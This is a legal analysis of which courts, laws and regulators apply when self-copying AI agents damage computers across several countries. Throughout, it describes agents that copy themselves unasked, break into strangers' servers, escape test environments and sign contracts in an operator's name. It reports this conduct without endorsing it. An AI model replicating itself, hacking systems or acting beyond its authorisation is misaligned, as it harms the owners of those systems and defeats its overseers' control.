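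Whether a country's courts can hear the case will probably depend on the operator's instructions. An operator who told the agent to spread wherever it could has chosen every place the agent reaches. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 1984, when it held that Hustler, a magazine sold nationwide, could be sued over its contents in New Hampshire, even though the state accounted for less than one per cent of its sales. If the agent copied itself unasked, the operator has the better argument against being sued there. That argument would be much weaker if the operator discovered a copy in Texas and left it there because the work was getting done, since the copy's presence would then be the operator's choice. The Ninth Circuit thought it enough that Shopify learned a customer's location before or shortly after it installed its software.

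When a copy is deployed, there is little room for dispute about jurisdiction. The contract with the host can itself count as a contact with the place where the case is brought, but there is no such contract when an agent breaks into a server. law.co.il's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Its Class Action Jurisdiction Over Foreign Companies Operating Online* (2026) reports that, in a case against the foreign online company 3Commas, the court counted the company's contract with Cloudflare among its links to California. 3Commas had hired Cloudflare, a Californian firm, to keep its website available, and the contract specified Californian law and courts.

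### The developer's contacts

The Texan company might do better against the developer. It can always sue in California, and under *Ford* it has a good argument for suing in Texas. If the developer advertises and sells the same model in Texas and the model does damage there, it should matter little that this particular agent started in Germany. In *Ford*, too, other people's decisions had brought the cars to the states where they crashed.

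The developer would reply that Ford's customers were driving Ford's cars as Ford intended, while the Texan company is not a customer and an agent is more than the model inside it. A recent ruling on a different question might help. JOLT Digest reports that in August 2026 an appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users. The court thought that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the assistant works through the browser on the user's own machine. By analogy, an agent's contacts would belong to the operator, not the developer. But the court was interpreting a law on computer access, and its reasoning works badly for an unauthorised copy, which communicates from a victim's machine. It would wrongly imply that the Finnish company attacked the clinic because the traffic came from its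 server.

### The European Union: where the harm happened

Courts in the EU share a set of rules, the Brussels I Recast Regulation of 2012, so a French and an Italian court decide in the same way whether they can hear a claim against a German company. The general rule, in Article 4, is that a claimant can sue a defendant in the courts of the member state where the defendant is domiciled. A company is domiciled where it has its registered seat, its central administration or its principal place of business. It doesn't matter where the claimant is based, so the Australian clinic can sue the operator in Germany for its whole loss.

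In tort cases, meaning claims for wrongs that are not breaches of contract, Article 7(2) also lets the claimant sue at "the place where the harmful event occurred". In *Bier* (1976), a French mine had discharged salt into the Rhine, and a Dutch nursery downstream complained that the water damaged its plants. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the harmful event had occurred both in France, where the mine released the salt, and in the Netherlands, where the plants were damaged, so the nursery could sue in either country.

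The nursery did not have to show that the mine had aimed its salt at it. In *Pinckney* (2013), a copyright case about CDs sold online, the Court of Justice confirmed that a claimant who uses this rule need not prove that the defendant directed its activity at the court's country. The question that is so hard in Texas therefore mostly does not arise in Finland. The Finnish company can probably sue the German operator in Finland because its machine was damaged there, even if the operator had never thought about Finland. The operator could argue that the Court of Justice also wants defendants to be able to predict where they may be sued, and that an agent, unlike a river, can end up anywhere. I do not expect this argument to succeed against a company whose own server was broken into in its own country, although no court has had to decide it.

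When one wrong does harm in several countries, the choice of court can limit how much of that harm a claim covers. In *Shevill* (1995), a woman in England sued a French newspaper for libel. The Court of Justice held that she could sue in France, where the publisher was based, for all of the harm, but that a court in any other country where people bought the paper could deal only with the harm in that country. If an agent damages machines in ten member states, a claimant may similarly have to choose between one suit in the operator's home country for all of the damage and a separate suit in each of the ten states for the damage there.

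In *eDate* (2011), the Court made an exception for online attacks on a person's reputation or privacy, letting the victim sue for all of the damage in the country where they have their "centre of interests", usually where they live. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, calls this a small revolution, because EU law otherwise makes claimants sue in the defendant's country. In *Kronhofer* (2004), the Court had ruled that an investor could not sue at home merely because he felt his financial loss there. If an agent published patients' records, the patients might be able to rely on *eDate*, but a company seeking its repair costs could not.

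### Why the server's location did not decide Wintersteiger

*Bier* also lets a claimant sue where the event behind the damage took place. *Wintersteiger* (2012) suggests that, for an agent, this would not be wherever the copy was running. Wintersteiger, an Austrian company that makes ski-servicing machines, sued a German competitor that had bought the name "Wintersteiger" as a search keyword on Google's German site. The Court of Justice held that the event took place where the advertiser had its business, because the advertiser had triggered the display of the advertisement. It declined to use the location of Google's server because that was too uncertain for the parties to foresee where a suit might take place. The damage could still be in Austria, where Wintersteiger had registered its trade mark.

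On this reasoning, the event behind the clinic's loss happened in Germany, where the operator started the agent, and not in Finland, where a copy was running. The clinic could object that a search engine only displays what the advertiser ordered, while the Finnish copy carried out a new break-in that nobody had ordered. The difference is real, but the Court's concern about unpredictable server locations is even stronger when software picks the server. The Finnish company doesn't need the clinic's argument, because it relies on the damage to its own machine.

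The clinic could also try to sue the Finnish company and the German operator together in Finland or Germany. Article 8(1) allows a claimant to sue several EU defendants together in the home courts of any one of them if the claims are so closely connected that separate trials might produce conflicting judgments.

Most of the Regulation's rules don't apply to the developer, because they cover defendants based in a member state and the developer is a Californian company. Each court instead applies its national rules, with some exceptions, for example to protect consumers. Treppoz expects much the same result in tort cases, because most countries accept the place of the wrong as grounds for jurisdiction. Some national rules go further. Article 14 of the French Civil Code allows a French claimant to sue a foreigner in France based only on the claimant's nationality.

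### England and Australia: serving a defendant abroad

English and Australian courts traditionally gain power over a defendant through service, the formal delivery of the claim. Cases are harder when the defendant is abroad. England has used its own rules for nearly all such cases since it left the Brussels system at the end of 2020. The claimant usually needs the court's permission to serve the claim abroad, and has to show a serious issue to be tried, a good arguable case that the claim fits one of the listed "gateways", and that England is the proper place for the trial. The tort gateway covers damage suffered in England. In *FS Cairo v. Brownlie* (2021), the UK Supreme Court read it broadly, allowing a woman injured in a car crash in Egypt to rely on the pain and losses she suffered after coming home.

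Australian rules are at least as generous to claimants. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, quotes the Federal Court's list, which includes claims over a wrong that caused damage wholly or partly in Australia. State courts have similar lists. In *Sapphire v. Luxotico* (2021), a candle company sued a former employee who had registered its trade mark in China. The New South Wales court held that an Australian company that loses money suffers the loss in Australia, an argument that failed in *Kronhofer*. The clinic could therefore bring the operator, the developer and the Finnish company before an Australian court without proving that any of them had Australia in mind. It might still have trouble collecting, because countries are much readier to claim jurisdiction than to enforce each other's judgments, as Svantesson observes.

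### When a court steps aside

A court with power to hear a case may still decline it in favor of another court. This doctrine is called *forum non conveniens*. Under the leading English case, *Spiliada* (1986), the defendant has to show that another available court is clearly more appropriate, and the claimant can then try to show that justice would not be done there. An Australian court will decline only if it is a "clearly inappropriate" forum, so it may keep a case that another country's court would handle better.

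American courts are more willing to dismiss cases brought by foreign claimants. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit over a plane crash in Scotland, although an American company had made the plane. It said that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight. The developer could cite this against the clinic in a California court. The clinic would answer that the evidence about the model's training and testing is in California, which is a strong argument if the case is about what the developer knew.

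Courts in EU countries have much less freedom to decline a case. In *Owusu* (2005), a British man injured on a beach in Jamaica sued the owner of his holiday villa, who lived in England. The Court of Justice held that a court that has jurisdiction because the defendant lives in its country can't refuse the case on the ground that a court outside the EU would be more suitable. So a German court could not turn the clinic away merely because an Australian court would be more convenient. The 2012 Regulation does let courts pause some cases when a suit is already under way outside the EU.

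### The courts open in the four-country example

The table covers a case in which the agent copied itself without being asked. It also includes the Texan company, which has some repair costs of its own, because the American rules matter most to a claimant like that.

| Claimant | Defendant | Courts open | Courts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic in Australia | Operator in Germany | Germany; Australia | Finland, in a joint suit with the Finnish company or if the event counts as having happened there |
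| Clinic in Australia | Developer in California | California; Australia | Finland and Germany, under national rules |
| Clinic in Australia | Company in Finland | Finland; Australia | Germany, in a joint suit with the operator |
| Company in Finland | Operator in Germany | Germany; probably Finland | none |
| Company in Finland | Developer in California | California | Finland, under national rules |
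| Company in Texas | Operator in Germany | Germany | Texas, if the agent's choice of place counts as the operator's |
| Company in Texas | Developer in California | California | Texas, if the developer sells the model there |

Australia is the only place where the clinic can clearly sue all three defendants together. Germany is the better choice if the operator has enough money to pay, since the clinic can collect there on a German judgment without a foreign court's approval. The contract between the operator and the developer may name a court for their disputes, but it doesn't bind the clinic, which never signed it.

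If nobody can find the operator, the rows for the developer and the Finnish company stay the same. A claim against the unknown operator is harder because the EU rules depend on where the defendant lives. In *de Visser* (2012), the Court of Justice let a German court apply the Regulation to a man whose address nobody knew, since there was no firm evidence that he lived outside the EU. But he was an EU citizen, and the claimant knew his name. An operator who rented computing power under a false name might live anywhere, so a court would have to decide which rules to apply without knowing who the defendant was.

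## Which country's law decides who pays?

Suppose the clinic sues the operator in Germany. The German court will hear the case but will probably decide it under Australian law. A court always starts with its own country's choice-of-law rules to determine which law applies.

The applicable law can decide who wins. California's AB 316, which stops developers from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, mainly helps victims whose claims fall under Californian law. Finnish law generally compensates purely financial loss only if it results from a crime or an exercise of public authority, or if there are especially weighty reasons. If nobody told the agent to hack, there may be no crime. The Finnish company might then have to show that a break-in that only altered software counts as property damage.

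Courts in every EU country except Denmark use *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, to decide which country's law applies to harm outside contracts. Britain kept nearly the same rules after it left the EU. The rules are meant to lead courts in every member state to the same law, so that a claimant gains little by shopping around for a court.

### Where the damage happened

Under the general rule in Article 4(1), the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, regardless of where the event behind the damage took place or where people felt its indirect consequences. The clinic's computers are in Australia, so Australian law governs its claim against the operator, even though the operator started the agent in Germany and the attacking copy was running in Finland. The Finnish company's claim falls under Finnish law because its machine is in Finland. Article 3 requires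 the court to apply the law that the rules select even if it is not the law of a member state.

Under Article 25, a state or province with its own rules on civil wrongs counts as a country, so the court would apply the law of, say, New South Wales rather than Australian law as a whole. Under Article 24, the court uses only the liability rules there, not Australia's choice-of-law rules, which might refer the case to a third country.

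Von Hein's *Forward to the Past* defends the general rule in Article 4(1) as fair to both sides. It argues that people can usually anticipate that their acts may cause harm in another country, and that victims can rely on the legal standards of the place where they keep their property and insure themselves accordingly. The argument about victims is just as strong when an agent copied itself unasked, but the argument about anticipating harm is weak, because the operator could not have known which country the agent would reach. In any case, Article 4(1) has no exception for an operator who could not foresee the place of damage.

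The operator might instead argue that, in a chain like the Palisade run, the direct damage occurred on the first machine and everything later was an indirect consequence. In *Lazar* (2015), relatives in Romania claimed for their own loss after a woman died in a car accident in Italy. The EU's Court of Justice treated that loss as an indirect consequence of the accident, so Italian law governed. But those relatives suffered only because someone else had died, whereas the agent broke into the clinic's own computers. The clinic's loss would have been the same if the agent had come straight from Germany. The clinic has the better argument, although no court has had to decide the point.

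Under Article 15, the applicable law governs almost the whole dispute, including who is liable, whether someone answers for the acts of another, how much the victim can recover, whether the victim's own fault reduces that sum, and how long the victim has to sue. The court hearing the case follows its own procedure and can refuse to apply a foreign rule that is plainly incompatible with its country's basic public policy. The preamble gives excessive punitive damages (sums meant to punish the defendant) as a possible example.

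If the clinic sues the Finnish company for leaving the copy running, a Finnish court would have to judge the company under Australian law, even though it did nothing outside Finland. Article 17 softens this by having the court take account, as a matter of fact and where appropriate, of the safety rules in force at the place and time of the event that led to the liability. If the Finnish company met Finnish security standards, the judge could weigh that in deciding whether it was careless. The operator could point to German rules in the same way, but complying with them would not be a complete defence.

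### Shared homes, contracts and agreements

If the victim and the defendant are based in the same country, Article 4(2) applies that country's law instead of the law of the place where the damage occurred. If a copy damages a German company's server in Finland, for example, German law would govern the company's claim against a German operator. A company counts as based where it has its central administration, but if the damage arises in the work of a branch, the branch's location applies instead. If the server belonged to the company's Finnish branch, Finnish law would govern the claim.

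Article 4(3) applies another country's law when the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country, usually because the parties already have a relationship, such as a contract. This will matter mostly for deployed copies, since an unauthorised copy on a stranger's machine comes with no such contract. If an operator rents machines in Finland under a contract governed by German law, and its agent damages the machines, a court could apply German law to the damage claim too.

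Article 14 also lets the parties choose the law. Anyone can do so after the damage has occurred, and businesses can also do so beforehand in a freely negotiated agreement. Their choice can't prejudice the rights of third parties, so a clause in the operator's contract with the developer can't stop the clinic from relying on Australian law.

### Five victims, five laws

Each of these rules applies to one victim's claim at a time. In the four-country example, companies in Texas, Canada and India also had to remove copies from their machines. If all the victims sued the operator in Germany, the court would have to apply the laws of an Australian state, Finland, Texas, a Canadian province and India to what one operator did on one day. The European Commission accepted in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council* (2003), the first draft of Rome II, that a court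 would have to apply several laws side by side if damage occurred in several countries.

The European Commission's *Application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025), which reviews the regulation's first fifteen years, calls the result a "mosaic" and finds it a particular problem for wrongs committed online. Judges may not know the foreign laws well enough, and translation and expert evidence cost money. A German judge must establish the content of foreign law without waiting for the parties to prove it, and often commissions an opinion from an academic institute. The cost of finding the law may be tolerable for the Finnish company, with 50,000 euros at stake, but it could exceed the claim of a household with an infected television box.

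A single break-in can lead to claims under two countries' laws. Rome II does not cover violations of privacy, so if the agent published the clinic's patient files, a German court would use Germany's national rules to decide which law governs the patients' claims. Those rules apply the law of the place where the defendant acted unless the victim chooses the law of the place of harm. The patients could therefore rely on German law if it suited them better, even though the clinic's own claim would be bound to Australian law.

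There is some case for using the escape clause in Article 4(3) to restore a single law, since one operator started one agent and treating the consequences as five unrelated wrongs seems artificial. The European Commission reports that scholars have suggested using the clause this way when misleading information about a security harms investors in many countries, and that one member state thought it would normally solve the problem in group claims.

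The text is a serious obstacle, however, because the main fact tying all five claims to Germany is that the operator started the agent there, and Article 4(1) applies regardless of where the causal event took place. If that fact were enough for Article 4(3), the exception would defeat the rule in nearly every case of cross-border harm. An operator could also reduce victims' protection everywhere by settling in a country with lenient laws. The investors' case is different because it has a natural alternative, the market where the security trades, and a self-copying agent has no such centre. A court will probably apply Article 4(3) to victims who had a contract with the operator, and the law of the place of damage to those who did not.

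An agreement under Article 14 is a more realistic way to apply one law to all the claims. Once the damage has happened, the operator and the victims may all prefer German law to paying for opinions on five foreign laws. A victim with a strong claim under its own law will want something in return for agreeing. If the parties can't agree, the court can group the claims by applicable law, an approach some member states recommend for collective actions.

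### When the claim is about a defective product

Claims against the developer may fall under a different rule, Article 5, which covers damage caused by a product. Unless the parties share a home country, the court applies the law of the victim's home country if the developer marketed the product there. If the developer did not, the court applies the law of the country where someone acquired the product, or failing that, the country where the damage occurred, in each case only if the product was marketed there. If the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that such a product would be marketed in the selected country, the law of the developer's home country applies.

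For the clinic, this means Australian law applies if the Californian developer sells the model in Australia. If it doesn't, the next candidate is German law, because the operator acquired the model in Germany, although lawyers may dispute whether that step suits a victim who never bought anything. An unauthorised copy arriving in a country does not count as marketing, since no one offered the model for sale there, so an agent can do damage in a country whose law Article 5 will not select.

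Finland belongs to a 1973 Hague convention on product liability, which takes precedence over Article 5 there, so Finnish and German courts use different rules. Von Hein notes that the two sets of rules do not always produce the same result. They do for the Finnish company, whose home and damaged machine are both in Finland.

It has been uncertain whether an AI model is a "product", because courts and scholars take the term's meaning from EU product liability law, which was written for physical goods. The law is changing this month. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's parliament passed its version in October. It covers apps, cloud services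 and AI systems, and is the first comprehensive revision of the country's product liability law since 1989. Products already on the market remain under the old rules.

### Who can use the new directive

Under the directive, anyone who develops a product is a manufacturer, and so is anyone who substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. An operator who retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards might therefore become liable as its manufacturer.

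Only human beings can claim under the directive, though, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The clinic and the Finnish company therefore can't claim. A Finnish household could claim if an agent deleted its family photographs to make room for a model's weights. An Australian patient harmed by the attack on the clinic could claim only if a court found that a member state's law governed the claim.

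Several of the rules would help that household. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as that of the person who launched the agent, does not reduce the developer's liability to the household. The household must still establish that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A model that obeys an instruction to hack may be less obviously defective than one that breaks into a stranger's television box unasked.

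The developer has a strong defence if the model escaped before its release, because a developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive defines both in terms of commercial supply or use in the EU, and a copy that moves itself out of a Californian laboratory does not clearly fit either definition. The defence could matter in practice, since the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during tests. Free and open-source software is also exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services would have trouble using that exemption.

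Inside the EU, the Product Liability Directive makes it less important that each country's law governs the damage that occurs there. If an agent damages private computers in ten member states, ten laws apply, but their product liability rules will be nearly identical.

### How American courts choose

The United States has no equivalent of Rome II. Each state has its own method for choosing which law applies, and a federal court that hears a claim under state law uses the method of the state where it sits. Until the 1960s, nearly every state applied the law of the place of injury, and around ten still do. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a passenger from New York was injured in Ontario while riding with a driver from New York. Ontario law barred such passengers from suing their drivers. New York's highest court applied New York law because the journey, the car and both parties had little to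 do with Ontario. Rome II would lead to the same result under its shared-home rule.

Many US states follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 145, a court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the event and the parties. It considers where the injury occurred, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. The court weighs these factors by their importance to the issue rather than simply counting them.

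Texas uses this method. In the Texan company's claim against the German operator, the injury and the victim are in Texas, the conduct and the defendant are in Germany, and the parties had no relationship. A Texan court with jurisdiction over the operator would probably apply Texan law, because the law of the place of injury usually applies when property is damaged. But it could choose the law separately for each issue, for example by applying Texan law to whether the operator was careless and German law, which doesn't allow punitive damages, to whether it should be punished.

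California courts apply the law of the government with the stronger interest in having its law applied. A court starts from California law unless a party asks for another. If the laws don't differ on the disputed issue, the court doesn't need to choose between them. If they do, it examines whether each government has a real interest in applying its own rule to the case. If both do, it applies the law of the government whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied.

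The clinic's claim against the developer shows how hard it can be to predict which law applies. Suppose Californian law allows punitive damages and Australian law doesn't. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed on a Californian road sued Californian drivers, who relied on Mexico's cap on damages. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the cap because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californians from paying. By the same reasoning, Australia has no interest in protecting a Californian developer, while California has an interest in deterring carelessness by its own companies.

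In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), however, the same court applied an Oklahoma time limit against a man who was exposed to asbestos there and fell ill after moving to California. The limit protected a boiler manufacturer, even though it was based in New York, because Oklahoma had an interest in setting the terms of liability for business on its territory. The developer could argue that Australia likewise has an interest in deciding how much companies that serve its market must pay. That argument may be harder to make for damage from an agent that entered the country uninvited.

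Flexible American choice-of-law rules could in principle let Californian law govern every victim's claim, on the argument that the decisive conduct was the developer's careless testing in California. But in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply Californian consumer law to car buyers across the country, even though Honda's American headquarters were in California. The court held that each buyer's home state had an interest in setting its own balance between protecting consumers and attracting business. A court may well be just as unwilling to apply Californian law to victims in five countries.

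This flexibility creates uncertainty. Under Rome II, a lawyer can work out in an afternoon which law governs the clinic's claim against the operator, while in California the same question may take a long hearing and an appeal. Von Hein reports that American opinion on Rome II is divided. One leading scholar called it a missed opportunity to adopt American ideas, while another recommended it as a model for American legislation.

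### Attempts to write a rule for AI

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable even when they were not at fault, and operators of other systems liable for negligence. Under the draft's own choice-of-law rules, the new liability would apply when an AI system caused harm on EU territory. For lower-risk systems, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would set the amount of compensation and the time limits for suing.

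Von Hein calls the draft a regrettable step backwards and compares it with American doctrine of the 1930s. The draft has no special rule for parties who live in the same country and no escape clause, and the parties can't choose another law. It covers only harm inside the EU, so if an AI system in Freiburg caused damage across the border in Basel, a court would have to apply Rome II instead. The draft also splits a single claim, with one law deciding whether the operator is liable and another deciding how much it owes and how long the victim has to sue.

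The split would have made cases more complicated. The missing exceptions matter less for an unauthorised copy, since its victims usually have no contract with the operator. In the four-country example, the limit to EU territory would oddly have let the Finnish company use the new liability while excluding the clinic, whose loss was forty times as large.

The draft never became law. In 2022, the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which covered only evidence and the burden of proof, not choice of law. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the agent incidents of 2026 have revived the subject of AI liability, including the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring liability rules back, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over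 AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the issue divides the centrist parties that support the Commission's president.

There is less pressure to change Rome II. The European Commission concluded in 2025 that it might be too early for AI-specific rules. Most member states had seen few AI disputes, and Rome II is deliberately technology-neutral. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, finds that Portuguese and German law face largely the same issues and that both address them mainly through EU legislation, supplemented by similar national rules. Cappiello (2026) is more worried, arguing in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm* that EU rules on AI and the rules on applicable law don't fit together well, which could lead to uneven enforcement between member states.

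The Commission's caution on the place of damage seems reasonable for self-copying agents, since Article 4(1) gives a clear answer for each victim. The number of laws that could apply is a stronger reason for reform, and other online wrongs raise the same problem.

### Contracts that agents make

An agent may also reach a foreign machine by renting it. Suppose the agent signs up with an Indian cloud provider in the operator's name, without asking the operator, and the provider sends a bill. The provider has agreed to host the copy, but the operator never approved it.

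A German court applies the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I. The parties can choose the law, and a cloud provider's standard terms usually do. If no law is chosen, the law of the service provider's home country normally applies. Kern points out in *From Code to Consent* that a party can sometimes rely on its own country's law to show that it never agreed. A contract valid in one country may then fail because the other country doesn't recognise a declaration by an autonomous system.

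National answers differ. The prevailing view in Germany treats an AI system as its user's tool, so the operator would probably have to pay if the order looked genuine to the provider. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that states can enact. It provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions, and otherwise the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. Under an optional provision, the other side can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. An ordinary server rental would rarely give the provider reason to suspect that.

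### German, Californian and Australian courts compared

The table assumes that the agent copied itself without being asked to and that the developer sells its model in Australia and Finland. The German court may not have jurisdiction over the developer.

| Claim | Law in a German court | Law in a Californian court |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic against operator | law of the clinic's Australian state | no power over the operator |
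| Company in Finland against operator | Finnish law | no power over the operator |
| Clinic against developer | law of the clinic's Australian state | Californian or Australian law, depending on the issue |
| Company in Finland against developer | Finnish law | Californian or Finnish law, depending on the issue |

An Australian court would instead apply the law of the place of the wrong, even if another country has a closer connection to the case. That place is not always where the loss falls. In *Voth v. Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), an accountant in Missouri had failed to warn an Australian group about a tax, and Australia's High Court held that the wrong had occurred in Missouri. The operator could argue by analogy that its wrong occurred in Germany, where it carelessly set up the agent.

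This argument might lead the operator back to Australian law. In *Neilson* (2005), an Australian woman fell down the stairs of a flat in China. The High Court applied Chinese law, including a Chinese rule that allowed the use of Australian law, and so decided the case under Australian law. If an Australian court treated German law the same way, it would ask which law a German court would apply, and a German court would follow Rome II and apply Australian law.

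If nobody can find the operator, choosing the law is easier than finding a court, because Article 4(1) depends on where the damage occurred, not on where the operator lives. The court would need to know where the operator lives only to check whether the victim lives in the same country.

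## Which regulators can act, and which have acted?

The clinic has to pay for its own lawsuit, choose a court and prove its loss. A regulator or prosecutor can act even if no victim sues, and can demand documents that a private claimant might wait years to see. But a regulator applies only the law of its own state or union, and legislatures differ widely on how far their laws extend beyond the border.

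### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's AI Act covers many companies outside Europe. Under Article 2, it applies to providers (developers) anywhere that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put an AI system into service in the EU. It also applies to deployers (operators) located in the EU, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

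Most agents are built on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. An agent is an AI system, meaning a model together with the software around it. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that regulators should treat agents as systems with duties of their own. The distinction between models and systems matters for jurisdiction because the EU AI Act covers a model's provider, as such, only if the provider has placed the model on the EU market.

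In the four-country example, the German operator uses the Californian developer's model, so the developer has very probably placed it on the EU market. If so, the Act covers the developer wherever the copies run. The copy in Finland matters only as evidence that the developer handled the model's risks badly.

The case is much harder if the developer has never offered the model in Europe and the model copies itself from a Californian laboratory to a Finnish server, because nobody supplied it to that server. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and that making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.

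The EU AI Act's rule about output looks more promising, since the Finnish copy produces output in Finland, but lawmakers had outsourcing in mind. The example in *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, is a European company that hires a foreign one to process data with an AI system and gets the results back. The recital extends the rule only to output "intended to be used in the Union", and if the agent picked a Finnish server for its graphics card, no person intended its output to be used there.

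The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, could reply that Article 2 does not mention intention. Pistillo points out that the EU's Court of Justice lets a recital help to interpret an article but not override it. Even if the Commission won this argument, it would gain little. The output rule concerns AI systems, and the Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment or medical devices. The duties that best fit a self-copying agent, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, belong to providers of the most capable models. Those duties depend on the model being placed on the EU market, so the Act is weakest for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

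Article 2 also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with exceptions such as high-risk systems. Anyone can build an agent from an open-weight model and a free harness. The model's developer may still have duties, but there may be nobody with duties for the agent as a whole.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that exist solely for scientific research. These exclusions are now the main point of dispute over the Act's reach, because the two incidents that interest the Commission, at OpenAI and Anthropic, both happened during tests.

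Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public, in October 2026, the dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the two positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

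Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The exclusion depends on whether the activity came before the model's release, and Article 2 has no separate rule for effects on the market. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines that as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a closed environment, and Anthropic believed its agents were in one.

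The Commission has other arguments that don't require an escaped agent to count as a product. Pistillo reads the Act and its code of practice as requiring providers to assess and reduce serious risks over a model's whole life, including its development. On this reading, once a developer sells a model in the EU, the Commission could look back at how the developer tested it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This seems the strongest argument, but it fails if the developer never releases the model in Europe.

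Companies also use unreleased agents for their own work, which goes beyond testing. Pistillo argues that when a developer lets staff in the EU use such an agent, it has put the agent into service there, and the model inside then counts as being on the market under the Act. Pistillo would read the exemption for scientific research narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, which requires such research to be small in scale and done under controlled conditions. On this reading, the Act would apply if a company's programmers in Dublin used an unreleased agent every day and it copied itself to a stranger's server. A test run entirely in California would still fall outside the Act.

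The preamble also exempts a company's own model used only for internal processes, provided it does not affect people's rights. An agent that has broken into a company and read its personnel files would have trouble meeting that condition.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Under Article 91 it can require documents and information. It can also evaluate a model and ask for access to it. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office, which does this work, had 36 people when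 the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

All of these powers apply to the provider. A recall would stop European customers from getting the model, but a copy on a Finnish server would keep running. Article 93 does not let the Commission wipe the server itself or order the Finnish company to do so.

### When American statutes apply abroad

American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange. They sued in New York because the allegedly false figures came from the bank's subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the securities fraud law covered only transactions in the United States, so the claim failed despite the events in Florida.

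*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test for applying American statutes to cross-border cases. A court first looks for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad. If there is none, it checks whether the conduct relevant to the statute's "focus", meaning its main concern, took place in the United States. The European Community and many of its member states had sued the tobacco company under an American racketeering law, accusing it of taking part in a money-laundering scheme. The Court held that parts of the law did apply abroad, but that a private claimant still had to show an injury inside the United States.

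In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Court held that effects in the United States are not enough at the second step. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trade marks, mostly on sales in Europe. The Court set the award aside because American trade mark law covers only the use of the marks in American commerce, even if sales abroad confuse American buyers.

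The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, passes the first step fairly easily. It protects computers that affect interstate or foreign commerce, and since 2001 the definition has expressly included computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication. The Act covered foreign hackers even before that change. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal court in Connecticut allowed the prosecution of a man who had broken into a local company's computers from Russia. One reason the Justice Department gave for changing the definition was that hackers often go through American machines on their way from one foreign country to another. The Palisade run took this kind of route, from Canada through the United States to Finland.

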